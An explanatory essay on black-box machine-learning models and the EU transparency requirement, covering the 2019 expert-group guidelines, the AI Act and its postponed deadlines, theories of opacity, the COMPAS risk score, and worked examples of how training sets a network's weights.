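# Black-box algorithms and the transparency requirement

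## What a black box is and what the transparency requirement asks

A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs an observer can see without knowing how it gets from one to the other. In artificial intelligence, the term usually refers to software that learned its task from data, such as programs that score loan applicants, rank job candidates, read X-rays or hold a conversation. Often even the developers of such a program cannot explain how it arrived at a particular output.

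An expert group appointed by the European Commission set out the transparency requirement in 2019 in response to this problem. It has three parts: traceability (keeping records that let someone reconstruct how an output came about), explainability (being able to give people an understandable account of how it came about), and communication (telling people that they are dealing with an AI system and what it can and cannot do). The EU's AI Act of 2024 made much of this legally binding, though some of the most important duties do not apply yet.

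### Two ways of deciding a loan

Suppose a bank wants a program that decides on loan applications. A lending officer could write rules for a programmer to turn into code. The rules might be to refuse anyone who missed a payment in the past year or whose debts exceed 40% of income, and to lend to everyone else. If the program refuses an applicant, the bank can find the line of code responsible and, even if the rule is a bad one, ask the person who wrote it about it.

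The other way is for the bank to collect records of 200,000 old loans, each showing facts about the borrower and whether they repaid, and run a procedure that searches for a formula to predict default. The result is a model, a function that turns an input (the applicant's details, as numbers) into an output (an estimated risk of default).

Many models today are neural networks, which consist of a great many small calculations called neurons. A common kind of neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes on the sum if it is positive and zero if it is not:

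output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Suppose a neuron receives an applicant's income in tens of thousands of euros, with a weight of −0.5, and their number of missed payments, with a weight of 1.2, and adds a constant of 0.1. For an applicant who earns €30,000 and missed two payments, the sum is −1.5 + 2.4 + 0.1, so the neuron passes on 1.0. For an applicant who earns €60,000 and also missed two payments, the sum is −0.5, and the neuron passes on zero. A person can still tell that this neuron picks out missed payments by people on low incomes.

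A network becomes hard to interpret when its neurons are arranged in layers. The first layer receives the applicant's details, each later layer receives the outputs of the one before it, and a last neuron gives the risk estimate. Unlike income or missed payments, the inputs to the later layers have no names. A small network with 20 facts per applicant, two layers of 100 neurons and one output already has 12,100 weights (20 × 100 + 100 × 100 + 100). The largest language models have hundreds of billions or more.

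These weights start at random values. Training means running an old loan through the network, measuring how far the prediction was from what happened (the loss, L), and working out for each weight whether a slightly higher or lower value would have reduced the loss. The procedure then moves every weight a small step in the better direction, w ← w − η·∂L/∂w, where η sets the size of the step. It repeats this with other loans many thousands of times. People choose the data, the number of layers, the measure of loss and the size of the steps, but not the individual weights.

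When training ends, the bank's engineers can print all 12,100 weights, so in one sense nothing is hidden from them. But no single line of the printout accounts for the applicant's refusal, and no person set the weights for a reason that would explain it.

### Where the term comes from

Electrical engineers worked with black boxes long before large neural networks existed. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and an early figure in cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), devoted a chapter to the idea in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). He describes an engineer who has a sealed box with input and output terminals. The engineer can apply any voltage to the inputs, record what happens at the outputs and try to deduce what is inside. Ashby thought this situation was very ordinary, and gave the example of a child learning to use a door handle.

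Ashby also pointed out that two boxes with different insides can behave identically, in which case no test at the terminals will tell them apart. Someone who can only submit applications to the loan model and read its answers may therefore learn a great deal about what the model does and still have several incompatible accounts of how it does it.

In *Pandora's Hope* (1999), the French sociologist Bruno Latour used "blackboxing" in a different sense, for the way technical work disappears from view because it succeeds. People in a lecture hall see a working projector as a single object. When it breaks down and a technician opens it, they remember that it has a lamp, a lens and a fan. On this account, something can become a black box without anyone hiding how it works or failing to understand it, because people have no reason to look inside while it works.

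In *The Black Box Society* (2015), the American legal scholar Frank Pasquale wrote about companies such as banks, search engines and credit bureaus, which collect detailed records about people and use trade secrecy to hide their own methods. The formula behind a credit score may be quite simple, and the company's staff may understand it, but the person being scored cannot see it.

People mix up these three uses in debates about AI, which matters because the remedies differ. If the bank keeps the rules in its hand-written program secret, the program is a black box to a refused applicant, and publishing the rules would fix that. Publishing 12,100 weights would not help anyone much. A system is therefore a black box only in relation to an observer, whose ignorance may come from secrecy, a lack of technical skill, or the complexity of the model.

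### Black boxing as a method

A black box is a state of ignorance. Black boxing is the decision to treat a system as a black box, often with good reason, because only its inputs and outputs matter for the purpose at hand.

The bank does this when it tests its model. It sets aside 10,000 old loans that were not used in training, runs them through the model and compares the predicted defaults with the real ones. The bank can do this without knowing the weights, and it could test the hand-written program the same way, so the two are easy to compare. Similarly, doctors gave patients aspirin from 1899 on the evidence that it relieved pain, about seventy years before the pharmacologist John Vane described how it works in 1971.

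How far you can rely on a black box depends on whether you can check its outputs. A bank that uses one to decide on loans can check only some of them. It finds out which borrowers default, but not whether the people it refused would have repaid, so its records don't show which refusals were mistakes. Even a high accuracy figure doesn't tell an applicant why the bank turned her down. A transparency requirement in effect limits black boxing by identifying situations in which good results alone are not enough.

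### The requirement of April 2019

Before European bodies had rules for learning systems, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies (2018), which advises the Commission, warned that the actions of such systems are "often no longer intelligible, and no longer open to scrutiny by humans". Its reasons were that nobody can establish how the systems reach their results beyond the initial algorithms, and that the data that shaped the systems may no longer be available. The second problem is much easier to solve than the first, since an organization can keep its data.

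In June 2018 the European Commission set up an independent High-Level Expert Group on AI and asked it for ethics guidelines and policy and investment recommendations, as Smuha recounted in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The group published a draft of the guidelines in December 2018, received more than 500 comments on it, and presented the final text on 8 April 2019, according to the Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). Transparency is the fourth of the seven requirements in the final text, and it covers the data, the system and the business model behind the system.

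*Traceability* comes first in the guidelines. Developers should document the data sets and processes behind a system's decisions "to the best possible standard", including how they gathered and labelled the data and which algorithms they used. They should also document the decisions themselves. The stated purpose of these records is to let people find out why a decision was wrong and prevent future mistakes.

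*Explainability* covers a system's technical workings and the related human decisions, such as where an organization chooses to use it. When a system has "a significant impact on people's lives", it should be possible to demand a suitable explanation of its decision-making process. The explanation should be "timely and adapted to the expertise of the stakeholder concerned", so a layperson and a regulator would get different explanations. Organizations should also be able to explain how much the system influences their decisions, why they designed it as they did and why they use it at all. The group accepted that making a system more explainable may make it less accurate, and that making it more accurate may make it less explainable.

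Under *Communication*, "AI systems should not represent themselves as humans to users", and people have a right to know that they are dealing with a machine. Where fundamental rights require it, they should be able to deal with a person instead. Practitioners and users should also learn what the system can do and where its limits are, which may include its level of accuracy.

The document allows for black boxes, although its part on explainability, taken literally, seems to ban them by asking for decisions that human beings can understand and trace. In an earlier passage on "explicability", one of the document's four ethical principles, the group conceded that an explanation of why a model produced a particular output "is not always possible", and it used the term "black box" for these cases. Other measures may then have to take over, among them traceability, auditing and open communication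 about what the system can do, provided that the system as a whole respects fundamental rights. How much explanation people need depends on the context and on how bad a wrong output would be.

I think the guidelines put off a decision here rather than contradict themselves. They do not settle whether the bank can refuse someone a loan based on a model it cannot explain, as long as it keeps good records and is open about using the model. They also do not specify what an explanation of the "decision-making process" must cover. It could mean a general description of how the model scores everyone, or the reasons for the decision in one applicant's case.

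The guidelines were voluntary. In July 2020, the European Commission followed them with the group's final assessment list, a checklist for developers and users of AI to examine their own systems.

### From guidelines to the AI Act

Most regulators had issued guidelines and recommendations, but the EU "opted for binding rules instead", Smuha wrote in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. In recital 27, one of the numbered reasons at the start of the Act, the legislators referred to the 2019 guidelines and described the seven principles as non-binding. The recital's description of transparency, quoted in the commentary *Transparency Obligations*, keeps all three parts: "appropriate traceability and explainability", and making people aware that they are interacting with an AI system.

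The Act covers only some software. Under the European Commission's *Article 3*, an AI system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The bank's model does this, but a program that only carries out rules written by people does not, and another recital excludes such programs. So the Act covers one way of deciding a loan and not the other, even though a refused applicant may find them equally opaque.

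For systems inside its scope, the Act sorts duties by risk:

- It bans a short list of practices outright.
- It places the heaviest duties on high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use, if the use is on a list in Annex III that includes credit scoring of individuals, hiring, education and policing. It can also be high-risk as a safety part of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a medical device, or as such a product itself, where the product needs an outside assessment.
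- It attaches disclosure duties to certain systems, such as chatbots and generators of images or text, whether or not they are high-risk.
- It leaves most other systems almost free of new duties. General-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, have rules of their own.

The duties also depend on whether you are a provider or a deployer. Under the definitions reproduced by the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator, a provider develops an AI system or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its authority, other than for personal purposes. If the bank buys its model from a software company, the company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. If the bank builds the model itself, it is both.

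This division changes who receives the transparency. The guidelines spoke of explanations for whichever stakeholder was concerned. For high-risk systems, *Recital 72* (Future of Life Institute) responds to opacity and complexity by requiring a design that lets *deployers* understand how the system works. The applicant comes later in the chain. When the Act was still a proposal, Busuioc et al. (2023), in *Reclaiming transparency*, objected to the whole approach because a provider who supplies the explanations also decides what outsiders get to see, with no external check on accuracy. The adopted Act partly meets this objection by giving authorities access to providers' documentation, but that access does not show that an explanation given to a bank is true.

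### The timetable and the missing standards

The high-risk rules for listed uses should have applied from August 2026. A few days before that date the EU postponed them through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Accounts of when it was adopted vary because the procedure had several steps: Parliament voted on 16 June 2026, the Council decided on 29 June, and the presidents of the two institutions signed on 8 July, the date in the regulation's title. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July. The timetable now looks like this:

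| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions and the first bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Disclosure duties (Article 50) |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market before August 2026; two new bans on sexual material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for listed high-risk uses, such as credit scoring (before the change: 2 August 2026) |
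| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products (before the change: 2 August 2027) |

Communication was the first of the three parts of the transparency requirement to take effect. The law firm COBALT noted that the disclosure duties kept their original date despite the postponement. The AI Act's detailed requirements for records and for systems that deployers can interpret will not apply to the bank's scoring model for another year.

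The delay in technical standards is a large part of the reason. The Act states its requirements in general terms, and providers are supposed to learn how much documentation or interpretability is enough from harmonised standards, which are technical documents from the European standards bodies. A provider who follows them is presumed to have met the law. In the regulation's recitals, the European Union attributed the new dates to the late standards and the slow creation of national authorities. Those dates are fixed, so the duties will apply in December 2027 even if the standards are still missing.

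Even then, the duties will not cover every model in use. A high-risk system already on the market or in service before the duties apply to it is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. For systems sold in many copies, only the first unit of the same type and model has to meet that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private bank that puts its loan model into service in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design has no such deadline.

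## Secrecy, lack of skill and complexity as sources of opacity

A refused loan applicant may not know how the bank's model works because the bank keeps it secret or because she can't read code. Even if the bank disclosed the model and she could read code, she could not find in the model's weights a reason short enough to state in one sentence.

Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, distinguished three forms of opacity. The first is deliberate secrecy by companies or states. A company may want to hide its method from competitors or from people who would game it, such as spammers who could evade a filter if they knew exactly how it worked. The second is technical illiteracy, since reading code is a specialist skill. The third arises because training a machine learning model adjusts a great many numbers at once, and the resulting way of computing does not match what Burrell called "the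 demands of human-scale reasoning and styles of semantic interpretation".

Burrell illustrated the mismatch with a small neural network that recognises handwritten digits. A person explaining how she recognises an 8 might mention two loops, one on top of the other. The network's middle neurons respond mostly to smudges of light and dark rather than to loops, bars or strokes, yet the network can tell the digits apart.

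Her other example was a spam filter. People recognise spam by its genre, such as the letter from a stranger who needs help moving a fortune abroad. The filter ignores the order of the words and gives each one a weight. Suppose "please" adds 0.3 to an email's spam score, "transfer" adds 0.2 and "meeting" subtracts 0.4. Anyone can check the addition, but a total made up of thousands of small weights doesn't correspond to the way a person would conclude that the email is a scam.

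Each form of opacity needs its own remedy. Disclosure to the public or to an auditor who promises confidentiality deals with secrecy. Education deals with illiteracy, as does a journalist or expert who can read the system for other people. For the mismatch, the bank could use a simpler model or researchers could find ways to interpret the complicated one. None of these remedies can replace another. Publishing the weights doesn't teach the applicant to read them, a mathematics degree doesn't give her access to the bank's files, and a simple model doesn't help her if the bank keeps it secret. Mann, Crook and colleagues (2023) likewise argued in *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems* that the best way to make a system transparent depends on why it is opaque. The remedies can still depend on one another, because outside researchers need access to a network to study its insides.

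### Opaque to whom, and when

*On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor*, a post on the blog digressionsimpressions, criticizes Burrell for not defining opacity itself. Humphreys (2009) had already defined it for scientific simulations in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, and philosophers now apply that definition to machine learning as well. A process is epistemically opaque to a "cognitive agent" X at time t if and only if X does not know at t "all of the epistemically relevant elements of the ...".

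Opacity therefore depends on the observer, as being a black box does, and also on the time. The bank's hand-written rules stop being opaque to the applicant when she gets a readable copy. The word "all" makes the definition strict, since a single unknown relevant element is enough to make a process opaque, though Humphreys noted that readers could easily construct a notion of partial opacity. Which elements are relevant depends on the process and the person. One mathematician may need to see a step in a proof that another finds too trivial to include.

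Under Humphreys's stronger definition, a process is *essentially* epistemically opaque to X if and only if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all the relevant elements. This definition doesn't mention time, because waiting would not help. He thought that most processes in computational science were essentially opaque to humans, since the calculations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce or understand. In *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, Alvarado (2021) objected to explaining opacity through the limits of the person, and argued that some cases in simulation and machine learning do not arise from such limits.

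Speed probably doesn't make algorithms opaque. Creel pointed out in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* that even the simplest calculation on a modern computer is too fast to follow, but people can inspect it afterwards. Size is a more serious obstacle, but only part of the problem. A clerk who needed ten seconds per multiplication could work through the bank's network for one applicant in about 34 hours and get the right score, but she still couldn't say why it was high.

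Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, distinguish systems that are opaque in practice from systems that are opaque in principle, and put all neural networks in both groups. But one of their reasons for calling a system opaque in principle is that people may not yet know the mathematics behind it. Since people could later learn that mathematics, this is ordinary opacity in Humphreys's sense. To call neural networks essentially opaque, one would have to argue that human minds could never understand them, and their size alone doesn't establish that.

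### Algorithm, code and run

Creel sets secrecy and illiteracy aside and asks what skilled people with full access may still fail to know about a program. She distinguishes three kinds of transparency:

- *Functional transparency* is knowing which algorithm the program carries out, meaning the high-level rules that take it from input to output.
- *Structural transparency* is knowing how the code puts that algorithm into effect.
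- *Run transparency* is knowing what happened on one particular occasion, including the hardware and the data.

Someone can have any of these kinds of transparency without the others. Cosmologists on the Dark Energy Survey, which maps galaxies, calculated the same model with two standard software packages. They had functional transparency, because they knew what both packages were supposed to compute. But they lacked structural transparency, and comparing the results exposed coding errors that the field had not noticed. On telescopes that hang from high-altitude balloons, cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics and corrupt the data, so the result can be wrong even when the algorithm and the code are correct. Only knowledge of the particular run would reveal this kind of error.

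People usually lack a high-level understanding of how a neural network works. An engineer can know exactly how the training procedure works and, at least in a small network, can trace every neuron's response to an image. But she still does not know what procedure the network has learned for telling images apart, or how much each neuron contributes to it.

These differences matter to the refused applicant. If a bank clerk left a digit out of her income, a record of the data entered about her would reveal the mistake, while even a perfect account of the algorithm would not.

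### COMPAS, a secret score that simple rules can match

COMPAS is a program that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, defendants answer 137 questions after their arrest, and the program returns a score from 1 to 10, with 8 and above labelled "High". Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018) reports that courts and other agencies had used it to assess over a million offenders. Its maker, Northpointe (now equivant), keeps the exact formula secret.

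The Wisconsin judge who sentenced Eric Loomis had seen his COMPAS score. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score because its workings were a trade secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him in State v. Loomis (2016). According to Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018), the court reasoned that he would have received the same sentence without COMPAS, though it urged caution in using the program.

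In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) tried to reconstruct part of the formula without access to it. Northpointe's documentation describes a weighted sum in which only the defendant's current age and age at first arrest can lower the score. These two ages are the same for someone whose first arrest is the current one. If nothing else raises that person's score, it should be the lowest possible at their age. So if the documentation is right, the lowest scores at each age should lie on a straight line.

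Using data from Broward County, Florida, researchers estimate that the raw score for general reoffending falls by 0.056 per year of age up to about 33, by 0.032 per year from there to 50, and by 0.021 per year after that.

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica used the same county's data to argue that Black defendants received higher COMPAS scores than white defendants, even after allowing for sex and criminal history. That analysis assumed a linear relationship between age and score, and Rudin and colleagues argued that its conclusion does not hold if the relationship is nonlinear. Their own reconstruction of COMPAS also rests on assumptions, and nobody outside the company can check it.

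Because the formula is unpublished, even the number of facts that go into the score is unclear. Critics often say 137, but equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* puts the number at six and explains that most of the answers are used to assess a person's needs, not their risk. The documentation that Rudin and colleagues quote lists five inputs for the violence score: two ages and three subscales, which draw on 26 questionnaire items.

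Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found in 2018 that COMPAS's hidden formula did not predict unusually well, which weakens one possible justification for its secrecy. A simple weighted sum of seven facts about each defendant was right 66.6% of the time, compared with 65.4% for COMPAS, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?*. A formula with only age and number of previous convictions did about as well. The company behind COMPAS replied that the researchers had probably built and tested the two-fact formula on the same data, which would inflate its measured accuracy. That is a fair concern in general, but a formula with two inputs can pick up few chance patterns in a large sample.

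Dressel and Farid also asked 400 people online to predict reoffending from short descriptions of real defendants, and on average they were right 62% of the time. This result is weaker than the one about simple formulas, though it made headlines. Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues, in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, objected that the volunteers, unlike judges, saw little except facts that predict reoffending well and learned after every guess whether they had been right.

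Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment and varied the conditions:

| Broward County data | Volunteers with feedback | Volunteers without feedback | COMPAS | Simple formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any new arrest (48% of defendants) | 64% | 62% | 65% | 68% |
| New arrest for violent crime (11%) | 83% | 60% | 89% | 89% |

The volunteers matched COMPAS only in the original setting, while the simple formula did at least as well as COMPAS in both. The 89% is less impressive than it looks, because predicting that no defendant would be arrested for a violent crime would do about as well.

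COMPAS is therefore a black box mainly because of secrecy, and *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) classifies it the same way. Disclosing the formula would fix most of the problem. However, Rudin and colleagues cite documented cases of people receiving wrong scores because their criminal records contained errors. A defendant can find such an error only by seeing the data behind his own score, so he needs run transparency as well as the formula.

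### Published weights and long programs

A language model with published weights is nearly the opposite case. Anyone with enough hardware can download it, run it and record every number it computes to produce the next word, though the developer may still keep the training data secret. This access does not make the model understandable, even to experts. The clerk with ten seconds per multiplication would need about 32,000 years to produce a single piece of a word from a model that uses 100 billion weights each time. Researchers now understand some of what happens inside such models, but they had to discover it by experiment, even though they could already see every number. A law that accepted published weights as transparency would therefore allow a model that its own developer cannot explain.

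Long programs written by many people can be opaque even if they use no machine learning. Creel discusses climate models, which scientists build by joining sub-models of the atmosphere, oceans, ice and vegetation. When the parts don't fit together, programmers add kludges, which are local fixes that make the program work but have no basis in climate science. A competent programmer can read any line, but after years of such fixes the program may no longer carry out the tidy algorithm its programmers intended, and perhaps nobody knows which algorithm it does carry out.

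Burrell's three forms of opacity have no obvious place for code that no single programmer fully understands. The code may be public, its readers are skilled, and people wrote all of it. Humphreys's definition fits better because it makes opacity relative to an agent, which can be one programmer or the whole team. The team may jointly know every part even if no member does. That still may not be enough, since Creel argues that someone can understand each step without seeing how the steps together produce the result. Good documentation, maps of how the parts interact, and rewriting the worst sections would help.

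The bank's hand-written lending program, which falls outside the AI Act, could end up in the same state after twenty years of patches.

### Deep opacity

Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, sorts opacity by who is ignorant and whether they could find out. In *shallow* opacity, the person affected doesn't know how a system reached its output, but the institution that uses it could find out and tell them. In *standard* opacity, the experts don't know either, as is usual with neural networks. In *deep* opacity, the experts cannot possibly know.

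Müller's argument for this last kind is about data. Suppose a hospital publishes its patient records with the names removed. Experts can test whether any known method would identify the patients, but they can't test methods that haven't been invented or combinations with data that hasn't been released. So no one can tell the patients what their records might one day reveal, and Müller concludes that the patients cannot give informed consent.

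The argument is sound for data of this kind, but deep opacity is a different kind of problem from the loan model's. It concerns what someone could extract from data, and it would remain even if every neural network were perfectly readable. It can also sometimes be avoided, for example with one of the privacy techniques that Müller describes. Suppose the bank asks 1,000 borrowers whether they have ever missed a payment, and has each toss a coin first. Those who get heads tell the truth, and the rest answer yes or no at random. If 400 say yes, about 250 of those answers come from the random half. The other 150 come from about 500 truthful people, so roughly 30% have missed a payment.

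The bank learns the rate but very little about any one borrower. A borrower who has missed a payment says yes with a probability of 75%, and one who hasn't says yes with a probability of 25%. A yes is therefore only three times as likely from the first as from the second, and no future method can extract more than that from the answer.

### Missing evidence about the world

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), the philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting a model to the real-world phenomenon it is meant to help explain, usually limits scientists' understanding more than the model's opacity does. For example, doctors can gain understanding from a complex network that classifies skin lesions because extensive research already links the appearance of lesions to cancer. A network that guesses people's sexual orientation from photographs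 of their faces is opaque in much the same way, but there is no comparable body of evidence linking facial appearance to sexual orientation, so its guesses don't explain anything.

Risk scores for defendants support her view. A formula with two inputs, age and previous convictions, is as transparent as a model can be. But in the Broward County data, "reoffending" means a new arrest. Creel notes that in the United States the chance of arrest for the same crime differs by race, so the formula may partly predict what the police will do. Evidence about policing might show how large that part is, but a closer reading of the formula won't.

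Doboszewski and Elder reach a related conclusion about images of black holes. They think astronomers can rely on machine-learning methods they don't understand, provided the results are checked with independent methods.

Sullivan's point does not make opacity harmless, though. In *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, Ratti (2026) describes how a network may label medical images as cancer because of non-medical information in the picture. Research on lesions supports the network's classification only if the network is responding to the lesion, and someone has to examine the network or test it with altered images to establish that. Sullivan was also writing about scientists who want to understand a phenomenon, whereas the refused loan applicant wants to know which facts counted against her. Evidence about why other people default will not tell her that.

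## Why the people who train a model may not know how it works

The engineers who trained the bank's loan network have full access to it, can read it, and know a great deal about it, but they still can't explain why it refused the applicant.

### What the engineers know and what they don't

The engineers know the architecture (the number of neurons and the connections between them), the training data and the loss function, because they chose them. They can also list every weight at any stage of training, and every multiplication that leads from an applicant's details to her score. Gyges points out in *Do we understand how neural networks work?* that they could hardly fail to know this, because someone had to write the mathematics as code before anything could run.

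Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, wrote in 2023 that "we understand the math of the trained network exactly". Its researchers can record every neuron at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and test the network on any input, which neuroscientists can't do with a brain.

The engineers don't know which patterns in the loans the weights encode. For instance, the network may count a recent change of address against young borrowers only. The engineers also don't know why training produced these weights when many others would have fitted the old loans equally well.

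Stein and Raidl (2026) distinguish two kinds of ignorance in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*. *Prediction opacity* means not knowing which real-world patterns a trained model encodes, and therefore why it gives its outputs. *Learning opacity* means not understanding the training process, including how the weights change, how fast the loss falls and where it stops falling. Someone could work out a finished network's method without knowing why training produced it, and an engineer could predict quite well how long training will take without knowing what the network responds to.

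### Gradient descent with two weights

The procedure that adjusts the weights is called gradient descent, and a very small network is enough to show every step of it. Suppose two neurons stand in a row, without constants or a cut-off at zero. One multiplies the input x by w₁, and the other multiplies the result by w₂, so the output is w₁w₂x. The training data consist of a single example, in which an input of 1 should give an output of 1. The loss is the squared error:

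L = (1 − w₁w₂)²

The slope of the loss shows how it responds to a small change in each weight:

∂L/∂w₁ = −2(1 − w₁w₂)w₂

∂L/∂w₂ = −2(1 − w₁w₂)w₁

Each weight moves against its slope. With a step size of 0.1, the rules are:

w₁ ← w₁ + 0.2(1 − w₁w₂)w₂

w₂ ← w₂ + 0.2(1 − w₁w₂)w₁

If both weights start at 0.5, their product is 0.25, which is 0.75 too low. Each weight therefore rises by 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.075, to 0.575. If both start at −0.5, the same calculation lowers them to −0.575.

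| Steps | Both weights, starting at 0.5 | Both weights, starting at −0.5 | Product in either case | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | −0.500 | 0.250 | 0.563 |
| 1 | 0.575 | −0.575 | 0.331 | 0.448 |
| 2 | 0.652 | −0.652 | 0.425 | 0.331 |
| 5 | 0.854 | −0.854 | 0.729 | 0.073 |
| 10 | 0.984 | −0.984 | 0.968 | 0.001 |

One run approaches (1, 1) and the other (−1, −1). The two trained networks give the same output for every input, like Ashby's boxes with different insides. Any other pair of weights with a product of 1 fits the data equally well, and a run that starts at (2, 0.1) ends near (2.03, 0.49). Where w₁ ends up at 1 and not −1, the only reason is that it started on the positive side.

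This example shows that the data and the loss may not determine the weights. It doesn't show that a model is opaque, since anyone can see that two minus signs cancel. Many differences between large networks are just as trivial. For example, swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, reorders the weights without changing the calculation.

Other differences are substantial. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on addition that wraps around, as hours do on a clock, where 11 + 2 = 1. With the same training data, small changes to the starting weights or the settings produced qualitatively different algorithms, and some networks ran several algorithms side by side. Large networks that fit the same old loans may also give different results for a new applicant, while the two-weight networks always give the same result.

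### Training as a complex system

Stein and Raidl argue that training is a complex system in the sense used in the natural sciences, where many parts interact and produce an ordered result without central control. The weights are the parts, and the training data are the environment. They identify three properties that make such systems hard to understand.

One reason is that training can be sensitive to its starting point. A standard example of such sensitivity is a simple model of population growth, x ← 4x(1 − x), where x is the size of the population as a share of the maximum. A population that starts at 0.51 is at 0.530 after ten generations, while one that starts at 0.52 is at 0.996. The two-weight network can also be this sensitive. Starting from (0.501, −0.5), it gets near (1, 1) in about fifty steps, but starting from (0.499, −0.5), it ends near (−1, −1).

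For realistic networks, Stein and Raidl cite evidence about the starting weights, which engineers draw at random from a chosen distribution. In one set of experiments, the choice of distribution changed the error on test data by up to 12%. In another, it determined whether training worked at all. They conclude that engineers lack "pragmatic understanding", the ability to foresee roughly what will happen without running the calculation.

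Another property is feedback. In the update rules above, the step for w₁ depends on w₂, and the step for w₂ depends on w₁. From (2, 0.1), the first step moves w₁ by 0.016 and w₂ by 0.32. In the bank's network, each weight's step can depend on all the others, and every step changes the slopes for the next one. Researchers have no manageable formula for the weights of a realistic network after a given number of steps, so they run experiments and generalise from the results. Stein and Raidl list the usual hazards of this approach: experiments that favour the result the researchers hope for, vague concepts, statistical tests whose assumptions don't hold, and findings that others can't reproduce.

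The last property is sensitivity to the training data, including their order. In a 2009 experiment, a network learned to tell rectangles, ellipses and triangles apart. Its accuracy on new shapes depended on whether, and for how long, it had first trained on simple squares, circles and equilateral triangles. In 2017 researchers changed a single training image too slightly for anyone to see, and this reversed a model's predictions for 16 of 30 test images. They designed the change to do this, so it is weak evidence about ordinary accidents in the data, but nobody could have foreseen the result by looking at the image.

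According to Stein and Raidl, nobody can remove these properties without fundamentally changing how networks learn, so "some sources of opacity in ML may be irreducible". They add that reducing opacity might be "a pipe dream", except by building interpretable models from the start.

### Whether complexity makes opacity irreducible

The comparison with nature gives this conclusion less support than it seems to, because scientists understand many complex systems quite well at a coarser level. Stein and Raidl's own example of feedback is predators and prey. Nobody can calculate which sardine a particular shark will catch, but in the 1920s Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra wrote down equations for the two populations:

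dx/dt = ax − bxy

dy/dt = cxy − dy

Here x is the number of prey and y the number of predators. Prey multiply at rate a, predators die at rate d, and b and c measure how encounters between them affect each population. Over a full cycle, the number of prey averages d/c and the number of predators a/b. Moderate fishing that catches the same share of both lowers a and raises d, so on average it leaves more prey and fewer predators. We can make this unexpected prediction about an intervention without tracking individual fish, and complexity supposedly rules out this kind of pragmatic understanding.

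The two-weight network also has a simple coarse description. Adding the two update rules shows that each step multiplies the sum w₁ + w₂ by 1 + 0.2(1 − w₁w₂). As long as the product w₁w₂ is below 1, this factor is greater than 1, so the sum moves further from zero and keeps its sign. Subtracting the rules shows that the difference between the weights shrinks. The sign of the starting sum therefore determines which solution training reaches, even from the sensitive starting points near (0.5, −0.5).

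Something similar happened with the starting weights of real networks. Researchers found that the distribution of these weights could decide whether training worked, and they also derived a good distribution. For neurons with n inputs and a cut-off at zero, a variance of 2/n keeps signals at about the same strength from layer to layer. With half that variance, the mean square of the signal halves at every layer, and after thirty layers about a billionth of it is left. This sensitivity turned out to have a short explanation, although Stein and Raidl are right that such rules are rare and that engineers often have to guess their settings and try again.

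Stein and Raidl accept much of this. In a footnote they concede that coarse-grained states of a complex system can have an exact mathematical description, and they end by suggesting that researchers look for the right level of coarse-graining for neural networks.

Stein and Raidl's argument is also about learning opacity. Even if nobody ever understood training, researchers could still study a finished network. Unlike the weather, it doesn't change while they study it, so they can copy it, run the same input a thousand times, and change one weight to see what happens. Stein and Raidl plausibly expect that a better understanding of training would probably help people understand trained models, but it doesn't follow that people can't understand a trained model until they understand its training.

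Gyges gives a different reason for pessimism, which applies to the finished network. If a system were so well optimised that nothing in it was wasted, no description shorter than the system itself would be correct, and nobody can hold billions of numbers in mind. However, engineers can often delete a large share of a trained network's weights with little loss of accuracy, so existing networks are not at that limit. The loan applicant also doesn't need a complete description, and there may be a short answer to what counted against her even if there is no short account of the whole network. A coarse law of training would not give her that answer, because it would describe general patterns and not individual decisions.

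### Grokking, a surprise in training

Engineers usually stop training a network when it has fitted its training data and its results on new data have stopped improving. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines 'Grok' Data?* (2024), a member of a research team at OpenAI went on holiday and forgot to stop training a small network that had memorised its training examples but was failing on new ones. When the team looked again, the network was getting the new ones right. The team's leader, Alethea Power, later described this to an audience as "weird".

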